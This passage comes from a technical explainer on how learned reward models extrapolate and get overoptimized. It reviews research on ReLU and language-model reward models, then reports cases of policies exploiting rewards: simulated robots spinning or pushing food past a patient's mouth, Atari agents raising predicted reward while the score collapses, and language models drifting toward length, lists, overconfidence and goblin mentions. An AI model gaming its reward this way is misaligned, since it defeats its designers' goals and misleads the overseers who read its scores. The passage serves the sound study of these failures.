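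Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favors a different extrapolation. In *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, Hanin (2021) describes the smallest-weight networks among all those with one input and one hidden layer that fit the data exactly. Past the last data point, they all continue the slope between the last two points. For the lemonade, this means a = 0, or truth B. Hanin doesn't study whether training finds these networks.

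If a unit is off for all the training data, only weight decay changes its weights, and a weak penalty may take a very long time to shrink them. Xu and colleagues used a decay strength of 0.00001. Even with their highest learning rate and smallest batches, ordinary stochastic gradient descent would have reduced such a unit's effect by only about 6% over all of training, so a would have stayed close to its initial value.

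The learning rate also affects the fit. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) proves that large gradient steps prevent a network with one input from fitting the noise in its labels, but the known guarantee on the error holds only strictly inside the data's support.

Training on sugar can change the score for salt. As in a linear model, the input weights for salt get no gradient from the labels. But training changes the output weights vⱼ, which multiply each unit's response to both sugar and salt. The slope for salt can therefore shift in a direction that depends on the random initial weights. A linear model can avoid this by starting with every weight at zero, but a ReLU network that started this way would never learn, because its hidden units would get no gradient.

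Two experiments show how much the random seed can matter. *Design principles for stable and generalizable data-driven discretizations* (2026) describes two networks that simulate how a wave moves, trained on the same step-shaped waves from different initial weights. When tested on a smooth wave, one extrapolated so badly that the simulation blew up after a few time steps. Training on smooth waves, which cover the full range of inputs, gave stable results. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), initialization and the order of the training data had no effect on accuracy within the training distribution, but either one could change accuracy outside it by more than 90%. Engineers can treat disagreement between networks trained with different seeds as a warning, though the networks can also all have the same wrong slope.

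### Does high capacity make extrapolation arbitrary?

A large network can fit almost any function, so networks that fit the labels can give arbitrary scores outside the data. Ziomek and colleagues show that even layer normalization guarantees nothing if one considers every set of weights that minimizes the loss, instead of only those that training from a random start would find.

More measurements within the same range may not help either. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, consider two candidate functions whose root-mean-square difference on the training range is ε. Given n measurements with normal noise of standard deviation σ, any test that tries to identify the true function has a success rate of at most

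Φ(√n × ε / 2σ)

for at least one of the two. A test on held-out data from the same range is subject to this limit. For truths A and B, ε is zero between no spoons and three, so the limit is 50%, no better than a coin toss.

Xu and colleagues reply that gradient descent doesn't choose arbitrarily among the functions that fit. The evidence supports them on the general shape, since ReLU networks do become nearly linear outside the training range, but a regular shape can still be wrong. Aguilar and colleagues trained a tanh network on one cycle of a sine wave. Its error was 0.3% within the training range and 155.9% over the next cycle. When they gave an identical network the sine and cosine of the input as features, its error was 0.3% in both ranges. If the true function had instead been a certain ninth-degree polynomial, which differs from the sine wave by less than 1.1% in the training range,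 the second network's error beyond that range would have been 99.8%. The features helped because they matched the true function, which the training data could barely distinguish from the polynomial.

Regularity can also make exploitation easier. If the reward is linear along each direction, the optimizer can keep increasing it by moving further wherever the slope is positive. With many features, there are many directions, each with its own slope βᵥ, and the optimizer will favor the steepest. Even if most of these slopes are about right, the network has probably overestimated the steepest one, as the optimizer's curse would predict.

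Some networks' predictions approach a constant instead of a line. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks with high-dimensional inputs on eight datasets, mostly of images. As the inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to approach the single answer that would minimize the training loss if the network ignored its input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the network's constant terms. This need not contradict the theorems about lines, which describe predictions as an input's features grow without limit, because a noisy or rotated photograph still has pixel values in the usual range.

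Drifting to a constant can make a system cautious. Some of Kang's networks predicted a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction for naming any class is −3.5, so a network that falls back on it will abstain, which scores higher. Preference labels provide no such default, because every constant score fits them equally badly. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to the drift, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network. Such exceptions are more likely to turn up when an optimizer searches for high scores than when the data changes in ordinary ways.

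## Reward models built on language models

A reward model for flights or lemonade works from measurements that an engineer chose. For text, a pretrained language model supplies the measurements. It turns the prompt x and the response y into a vector h(x, y), and a linear head turns that vector into a score:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the typical design. The vector is the language model's last hidden state, which it would otherwise use to predict the next token. The head's weights w start at random values, and training usually adjusts both the head and the language model to minimize the Bradley-Terry loss. Some engineers freeze the language model and train only the head, which gives the linear reward model described earlier and makes a Bayesian treatment of w practical.

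As in any linear model, a label then raises the score of every response whose vector points the same way as the difference between the preferred and rejected vectors. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) points out that the label's effect on a new response depends only on that response's vector, not its wording. A label can therefore raise the score of a response in another language.

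### Distance between texts

Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10^51 different strings of ten tokens. Nearly every response a reward model scores is therefore new, and falls outside the support if support means the exact texts that people compared. Wording is a poor measure of how far outside a response falls, because "The dose is safe" and "The dose is unsafe" differ by only two letters, while a good paraphrase may share no words with the original. Researchers often measure the distance between hidden vectors instead, because the reward model's head computes the score from the hidden vector alone, so two responses with the same vector get the same score.

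Pretraining largely determines which texts have similar vectors. Suppose a reward model scores written descriptions of lemonade, and only two entries of the vector matter: the number of spoons of sugar and how unpleasant the drink sounds. The lemonade labels give sugar a weight of 1, and labels about other food, such as burnt toast and oversalted soup, give unpleasantness a weight of −2. One base model represents each spoon beyond three as a unit of unpleasantness, because its pretraining text describes such drinks as sickly, so each of those spoons lowers the score by 1. Another base model represents extra sugar only as extra sugar, so the same spoons each raise the score by 1.

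| Spoons of sugar | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the first base model | 0 | 3 | 1 | −4 |
| Score with the second base model | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

The two reward models have the same labels and head weights, but the first reproduces truth A and the second reproduces truth B. The difference comes from pretraining, because the lemonade labels are consistent with both truths. Relying on pretraining is often an advantage, since no engineer had to think of sickliness in advance. But if people prefer ten spoons, the first base model is the wrong one, and no one could tell that from the lemonade labels.

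### Love, freedom and the base model

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. They gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer.

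One developer built two of the reward models using the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear disproportionately in rejected responses. If so, the low scores for hateful or unsafe text have carried over to any mention of the people it targets.

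Across all ten models, the base model's role is less clear. It explains about a quarter of the variation in how far the models' rankings differ, but in a regression that also included each model's position on the RewardBench leaderboard, position had a coefficient of 0.69 and base model only 0.05. The two factors are hard to separate in this sample because the three models highest on the leaderboard all use the largest Gemma, and the six Llama models all rank between 10th and 20th.

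Common words also tended to score higher. After an adjustment for how positive each word is, this effect remained significant in five of the ten models when the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, and in eight when it asked for the worst. The effect may come from pretraining, where language models learn how common words are, since there is no obvious reason why a word's frequency should make it a better answer.

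In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran better-controlled follow-up tests. They asked the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question and used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency, such as "success", and communion, such as "family". When the question asked for something good, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for something bad, the pattern reversed. The Gemma models' ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama models. The base models' probabilities for these words showed the same split before any reward modeling.

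They then trained new reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed for about a third of the training and then stopped narrowing. With subsets of another dataset, ranging from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the gap, and closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. That number may not hold for other base models. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. An existing pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000, although their training method was designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text and may have preserved its biases too.

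The experiment's one-word answers probably exaggerate how much pretraining influences everyday scores. Preference datasets consist mostly of longer responses, so few labels bear on whether "love" is a better answer than "freedom". This scarcity of labels makes the experiment a good test of extrapolation. The experiment also suggests that an ensemble of reward models built on the same base model will tend to share that model's leanings.

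### The reward model inside a policy

In the same paper, Christian and colleagues compared base models without using a reward model. They scored each word by how much more probable it was under one language model than the other, with extra weight for words that at least one of them was likely to use. In all 21 pairings of a Llama with a Gemma, "freedom" scored higher than "love" when positive scores meant that a word was more probable under Llama.

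A probability ratio can serve as a reward because of the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/τ) and divides by Z. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ log (π(y) / π_ref(y)) + τ log Z

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference policy. Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two of them are compared. DPO puts the first term into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the labels. The trained policy then contains an implicit reward model, in contrast to the explicit one with a linear head.

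Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models built on language models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. On held-out data from the training distribution, the explicit model was more accurate in only 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, it was more accurate more than 90% of the time. Across five settings with shifted data, the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most. After two more rounds of DPO on newly generated responses, the policy beat GPT-4 in 13.9% of comparisons when the explicit model picked the preferred responses and 11.1% when the implicit model did.

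Razin and colleagues show that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize good responses without learning to write them, contrary to a popular explanation that its job is harder because it must do both. An implicit model can score every correct response at least δ higher than every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct responses by a factor of no more than e^(δ/τ). If that probability starts near zero, it can stay near zero. They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, but generated no correct routes.

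They trace the difference to individual tokens. A language model keeps an output vector u for each token and makes the token's probability proportional to e^(u · h(x)). If each response is a single token, the implicit reward gap between two responses depends on

(u_preferred − u_rejected) · h(x)

With h frozen, a label changes only the output vectors of the two words it compares. If people prefer "yes" to "no", training changes the vectors for those words but not the ones for "sure" and "nope", so the implicit rewards of "sure" and "nope" stay equal however long training continues. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on tokens absent from the labels is exactly 50% in this setting. An explicit model can do better, because the score of "sure" also rises if its hidden vector resembles the one for "yes".

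With longer responses, an implicit reward model can rank an unlabeled pair in the wrong order, which is worse than scoring it as a tie. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of words that could have replaced it, so training on a label can lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase of the preferred response. Razin and colleagues showed this with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Four ways of agreeing were labeled as better than four ways of disagreeing. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit models about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

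They then trained both designs on larger datasets, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
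| Mathematics | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit design handles new wording better, but it doesn't extrapolate better in general. When models were trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code, the implicit ones did ten points better, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. When models were trained on mathematics alone, neither design did much better than chance on chat and code. This helps to explain why the explicit models won so consistently in 2024, since Lin's team mostly tested shifts between collections of chat, question answering and summaries, where much of the change may have been in wording.

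### The length of the hidden vector

The explicit design has a weakness of its own, according to Hong and colleagues. They split the score into three factors:

r = ‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos ψ

Here ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths, or norms, of the two vectors, and ψ is the angle between them. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, ‖w‖ stayed close to its initial value of about 1. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses widens, so training widened the gap by changing h. The distance between the two responses' hidden vectors grew steadily, and so did the spread of that distance across pairs. Hong and colleagues propose that too much spread in the hidden norms is a main cause of overoptimization, because it makes scores overconfident and unreliable on new text.

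Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds a penalty to the loss for each batch of training pairs:

λ × (average score of all responses in the batch)²

One regularizer for these reward models is described as a penalty on extreme scores, but scores of 100 and −100 in the same batch cancel out. Over many random batches, it penalizes pairs whose average score is far from zero. The Bradley-Terry loss ignores that average, so the labels leave it undetermined, and the regularizer adds the assumption that it is near zero.

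One test of a regularizer for reward models used an existing reward model to label responses from 17 language models. New reward models were trained on about 51,000 of the resulting comparisons, some with the regularizer and some without. Their agreement with the labeling model was measured in four cases: prompts and language models seen in training, new prompts, responses from four new language models, and new prompts answered by those new models. The main measure was Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For one reward model trained without the regularizer, τ was 0.705 on new prompts and 0.587 when the language models were new as well. The regularized models agreed best with the labeling model in all four cases.

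The advantage carried over to reinforcement learning. With the ordinary reward model, the score from the labeling model stagnated in the second half of training, but with the regularized one it kept rising. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies both the content and the style of responses, the gains came at a price:

| Strength of the penalty (λ) | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
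|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The penalty made the reward model more accurate on pairs with subtle differences and less accurate on pairs with obvious ones, while overall accuracy barely changed. This can be worthwhile, because earlier work found that accuracy on the hard pairs was the best predictor of policy quality. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, a policy trained with λ = 0.001 won slightly more comparisons than one trained with the ordinary reward model (9.0% against 8.4%), and its responses were 39% shorter.

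These results support the remedy more than the explanation. Hong and colleagues plot norms from about 174 to 186 for a Qwen model and from 91 to 93 for a Llama model. At a fixed angle, making the vector 7% longer changes the score by only 7%, so norms in these ranges can't produce extreme scores by themselves. A loss that didn't depend on the size of the scores also did worse than the ordinary loss in every case, which suggests that size carries some useful information.

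### Reward models that write before they judge

A generative reward model reads a prompt and two responses and writes a verdict, often after some reasoning, instead of computing a score with a linear head. In principle, this lets it apply more of what it learned in pretraining to a response unlike any in the labels. A simple version skips the reasoning and scores a response by the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the response is good. Razin and colleagues found that their main conclusions about explicit models still held for this version.

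In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested longer reasoning on data that differed from the training data. They trained several kinds of reward model from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the same 6,000 comparisons. Their method, Think-RM, first trains the model to imitate long chains of reasoning, then uses reinforcement learning to improve its verdicts.

| Test data | Linear head | Short reasoning | Think-RM |
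|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 75.6% | 81.0% | 81.5% |
| Related but harder data | 71.9% | 72.0% | 73.3% |
| RewardBench | 78.1% | 80.8% | 86.4% |
| RM-Bench | 68.3% | 67.8% | 75.1% |

Short reasoning, learned from human-written explanations, helped most on familiar data and not at all on RM-Bench. Long reasoning gave its largest gains on the two outside benchmarks but used more than a thousand tokens per verdict. The comparison favors Think-RM because six thousand labels are few for a linear head, and because Think-RM also learned by imitating the reasoning of a model with 32 billion parameters.

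Other comparisons give mixed results. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that generative reward models don't consistently beat those with a linear head, and that small reasoning models can trail even the weaker of them. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found a clearer advantage for a generative model in a related task, predicting during reinforcement learning how well a response will turn out. Its error was modestly lower than the other model's on data similar to its training data, and more than 50% lower on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems.

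All these tests use fixed data, and the advantage can disappear when a model is optimized against the reward. *RRC* (2026) trained both kinds of reward model from the same language model and labels. The generative one was much better at ranking responses, but most of its advantage disappeared in reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to the way verdicts were converted into scores, which used the probability of the verdict's token even though the model had been trained only to compare responses.

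In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) avoided that conversion by training the policy with DPO directly on judges' verdicts about fresh pairs of its stories. They trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter "gold" judge. On a fixed set of human-written stories, judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately, at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the gold judge gave a higher rating to the policy trained with the judge that answered immediately.

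When the judge and policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy's Elo rating peaked at 961 with the immediate judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. By the last common measurement, the policy trained with the reasoning judge had fallen to 501, below the 542 reached with an untrained reasoning judge. Reasoning judges saved partway through training could also produce better policies than the finished, more accurate versions.

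It is too early to blame reasoning itself, because the reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning and the others by imitating the gold judge's verdicts. The gold judge also answers without reasoning, so it may share blind spots with the non-reasoning judges. Raychev and colleagues rated some of the policies with a different judge, but the overall result was inconclusive.

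## How agents have exploited learned rewards

It is hard to tell what a policy that writes stories has exploited, because one judge can only be checked against another. Exploits are easier to diagnose in simulated robots, because the experimenter writes the true reward, can measure a reward model's mistakes against it, and can watch what the robot does.

Tien, He and colleagues tested whether a reward model that predicts preferences well also trains a good policy (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2022). For each task, they recorded 324 trajectories from expert policies that acted at random between 0% and 100% of the time. A program used the true reward to compare every pair, producing 52,326 preferences. The reward model was a neural network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. They then used reinforcement learning to train policies on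 its scores for a million steps.

In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a patient's arm. In each pair of numbers below, the first belongs to the policy trained on the learned reward and the second to a policy trained on the true one:

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Learned reward | True reward | Success |
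|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

Reinforcement learning did its job here. On every task it found a policy that the reward model scored higher than the good one.

In Feeding, most trajectories approach the mouth from in front, where the signed and absolute distances to the mouth rank the spoon's positions in the same order. The network learned the signed distance, with a nearly constant slope, so its score keeps rising as the spoon passes the mouth and moves behind the patient's head. The true reward bends at the mouth, as truth A in the lemonade example bends at the third spoon of sugar, and few labels lie beyond the bend.

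The Reacher arm folded up and spun. Faster states happened to have slightly higher true rewards in the training data, so the network learned a small positive slope for speed. This did little harm on held-out pairs, where the arm never spun very fast. But the arm could spin so much faster that even a small slope added more predicted reward than reaching the target.

In Itch Scratching, the robot swung the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. The reward network had also learned a signed distance, but extrapolation may be only part of the explanation. A scratch requires contact, movement since the last contact and limited force, and the network never learned this combination. When Tien and colleagues gave the network a feature that indicated a scratch, performance improved sharply.

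Increasing the number of preference labels of the same kind from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% on Feeding, but only from 4% to 10% on Reacher and from 0% to 1% on Itch Scratching.

Extrapolating a linear trend can also give accurate rewards. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal runs, the true reward is mostly forward speed. A reward model trained on 52,326 preferences gave a score of 816 to the policy trained on the true reward and 191 to the policy trained on the reward model's scores. The second policy was still poor, but this time because reinforcement learning failed to find the higher-scoring behavior.

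### Distractor features

The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the action. The reward model also received joint angles, angular velocities and the target's coordinates. The policy did much better when Tien and colleagues removed these distractors, and it did worse the more of them they left in. Without a feature for speed, the network had no direct way to reward spinning.

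Removing distractors did not help on Feeding because the true reward uses the signed distance. Leaving out irrelevant features can keep the network from learning a false trend in one of them, but it provides no information about where the reward's slope should change along a relevant feature.

Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing the policy for leaving the labeled states, using a classifier to estimate how far it had gone. The policy exploited the classifier as well, and performance got worse.

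### Errors inside and outside the support

A reward model can also fail this way on states much like the labeled ones, where it isn't extrapolating, because the labels are mistaken or the model lacks a feature that people care about.

A reward model can learn a spurious correlation because its training data lacked the relevant examples or because it fit the data poorly. If two features always moved together in the labeled examples, the error appears only in states where they separate, which lie outside the support of the training data. If the features sometimes separated in those examples, the labels showed which one mattered, and the model failed to learn it.

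Tien and colleagues measured both kinds of error with EPIC, a distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states. EPIC ignores differences that can't change the best policy, such as scale and potential shaping. They computed the distance from the true reward on the labeled states and again on the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning. Each pair of rows is a separate test:

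| Reward model | Distance on labeled states | Distance on visited states |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network (128 and 64 units) | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network (three layers of 256) | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Labels without noise | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| All relevant features | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Some relevant features hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The larger network was closer to the true reward on labeled states but further from it on the states the policy visited. An engineer who compared the two networks on held-out data would probably have picked the worse one. In tests with trained policies, extra capacity helped consistently only on Feeding with the largest dataset, and it tended to hurt with 780 preferences.

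Noisy labels had a similar effect, although the differences are small and come from three seeds. Wrong labels inside the support caused damage outside it, even in a test where fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong.

In the last two rows, by contrast, the reward model for Feeding could not observe what happened to the food and was already very inaccurate on the labeled states. The policy trained on it brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. When the reward model had every relevant feature, the success rate in the same test was 97%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the policy didn't need the missing information.

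Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six gridworld tasks around spurious correlations. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. When the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, calm water coincides with success, but the water also calms if the agent stops anywhere else. In the other three tasks, 90% of the training layouts share an irrelevant pattern, such as a goal in the same place, and the other 10% can break it.

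Ordinary preference learning often learned the wrong goal. On one of the water tasks, its average return over five seeds was 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8, mainly because some runs learned the real goal and others did not. For the tasks with changing layouts, the benchmark doesn't separate errors on states the labeled data covered from errors on states it didn't. One layout in ten could have corrected the model, so some of the errors may be on states the data covered.

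### Frozen rewards on Atari

Another way to tell the possible causes apart is to have people keep labeling the agent's new behavior. If the exploitation disappears, missing labels were probably the cause.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports this comparison for nine games. The reward model was a convolutional network that scored the screen, and the agents combined deep Q-learning with human demonstrations. In most experiments, a program labeled pairs of 1.7-second clips according to the game's own score. It gave 500 labels at the start and 6,300 more while the agent trained for 50 million steps. Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

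The frozen reward model did not work significantly better than continued labeling in any game, even though it was fully trained from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it worked much worse, and the game score collapsed while the predicted reward rose dramatically. With continued labeling, the score sometimes dropped as the predicted reward rose, but the exploitation didn't last because the labeler soon saw clips of the new behavior.

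These results are good evidence that the reward models extrapolated badly. The labels came from the true score, and in most games the reward model matched that score reasonably well on the play of a successful agent, so the errors probably arose in situations the first agent had not shown the labeler. However, the plots of collapsing scores show only one run per game, and Ibarz and colleagues don't measure how unfamiliar the exploited screens were.

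When people supplied the labels, some errors clearly occurred in states the labels covered. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeler penalized deaths, which the game score ignores. Labelers also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but the resulting rewards trapped agents in repetitive behavior. Such labels would have preserved the error even if they had closely tracked the agent's current behavior.

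### New agents on finished rewards

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested reward models mainly by retraining. They trained a first agent alongside the reward model, froze the model, and then used it to train new agents from random starting weights.

In HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the first agent trained while the labels came in, from one million steps to eight million. Longer training improved the first agent, but new agents trained on the resulting reward models did worse. Each setting had ten reward models and five new agents per model. The reward model was a network with two layers of 256 units, and every run used 2,000 comparisons with labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model.

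They hypothesize that a well-trained first agent produces mostly good clips, so few labels cover the stages between flailing and running that a new agent must go through. The gap in the labels is therefore at the start of the new agent's training, rather than beyond the best behavior anyone has seen. This may also explain why Tien and colleagues got better results on HalfCheetah, where their trajectories ranged from random to expert.

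The second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The first agent mostly stayed there, so the labels gave little information about the outside room. With a single network as the reward model, some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many earned close to nothing. The network had given some outside cells high scores that the data didn't support.

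Each cell had its own input, so the score of any cell that no labeled clip entered depended on random starting weights. An optimizer can exploit the reward model if even one of these cells scores too high.

When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, the false peaks shrank and every new agent did at least as well as the first agent trained on the same reward. The first agents performed about the same with one network or five, so the usual test, which measures only the first agent, would not have shown the difference.

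*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the retraining test on rewards that add a learned correction to an existing proxy. The repaired rewards mostly worked for new policies trained with different seeds. Longer training improved the results in a simulated pandemic, but the number of steps could matter a great deal in other environments. The paper advises training a new policy for as many steps as the repair used. This sensitivity to training length fits the extrapolation explanation, since longer training can reach states that the repair never covered.

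### Longer answers

Length is the best-known feature of learned rewards that language models have exploited. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and policies from 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT has human judgments of long answers, Stack uses upvotes on technical questions, and RLCD has synthetic preferences between chat responses. They optimized the policies using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a KL penalty.

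To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, they compared responses from before and after training within groups of similar length:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after | 100 / 230 | 203 / 257 | 59 / 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Labels that favor the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
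| The same correlation after balancing the labels | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" found that length accounted for 98% of the gain in reward on WebGPT. When a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length replaced the reward model, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% with the learned reward. The judges were language models, which may favor longer answers themselves, but they didn't choose on length alone. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave longer answers than training on the formula did, yet won only 48% of comparisons.

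Part of the problem arose within the distribution the labels covered. The labels favored longer responses only slightly, but the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length. In most of their confident mistakes on the training data, the models scored the longer response higher when the labeler had preferred the shorter one.

Singhal and colleagues tested whether the labels caused reward to correlate with length by removing examples until longer and shorter responses won equally often. Balancing the data this way worked on Stack, where the policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens and the judges preferred them to the ordinary policy's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT the correlation vanished, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD the correlation barely moved, so a simple imbalance in the labels can't have been the only cause there.

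Extrapolation may also have contributed, since the trained WebGPT policy's answers averaged 230 tokens, against 169 for the labeled answers. But the experiment doesn't measure the reward model's accuracy at each length, so it doesn't show how much each kind of error contributed.

An obvious way to discourage long responses is to subtract a penalty for each token. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a leading open 8-billion-parameter reward model. It used GRPO, which scores several responses to a prompt and favors those above the group's average. At the highest penalty, responses shrank from 204 tokens to 170. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy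 stayed at their starting levels.

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure toward longer answers became pressure toward more confident ones. The result doesn't show whether the reward model had learned from its labels to favor confident wrong answers or scored them too highly because they were unlike the answers it was trained on.

The paper also proves that no score on a fixed test set can show whether a fix works or just moves the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set. The same corrected reward model can help one starting policy and harm another, but its score on the test set is the same in both cases. None of the 30 published fixes the paper surveys was reported with enough information to tell whether it worked or moved the problem.

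### Lists, bold text and goblins

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) controlled what the labels contained. They started with about 71,600 comparisons, removed every response with the formatting they wanted to study, and trained a reward model from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Then they added a small number of pairs in which the formatted response always won. They tested with 200 pairs of responses that differed only in formatting, so an unbiased reward model should choose the formatted one half the time.

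| Added pairs | Prefers lists | Prefers bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.7% with lists | 77.5% | not reported |
| 0.7% with bold text | not reported | 88% |

So roughly 500 pairs were enough to create a strong bias. This is an error inside the support, because the added labels rate formatting as better and the reward model learned that preference. With so few other examples of formatting, nothing in the data contradicted those labels.

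The first row is closer to extrapolation. That reward model had seen no labels with bold text but still slightly preferred it, by about two standard errors. Policies trained with DPO on its choices also used more bold text and lists than before. The experiment doesn't show whether the preference came from pretraining, or whether the better responses may have been formatted more often.

People share some of this preference for lists. In about 50,000 votes by users of a chatbot leaderboard, 39% of the preferred responses contained lists, compared with 32% of the rejected ones.

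Methods that kept generating and scoring new responses amplified the biases more than DPO on a fixed batch did. A version of DPO that did this was about as biased after 20,000 pairs as the fixed-batch version was after 60,000, and it then became more biased.

A similar bias affected ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the model's growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for its optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward scored responses with these words higher than responses to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output.

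The policy then generalized the habit to responses without the personality. The reward had never applied there, so even a perfectly accurate reward model for those responses would not have been used. OpenAI doesn't describe the data behind the reward, so it is unclear whether creature words were common in it.

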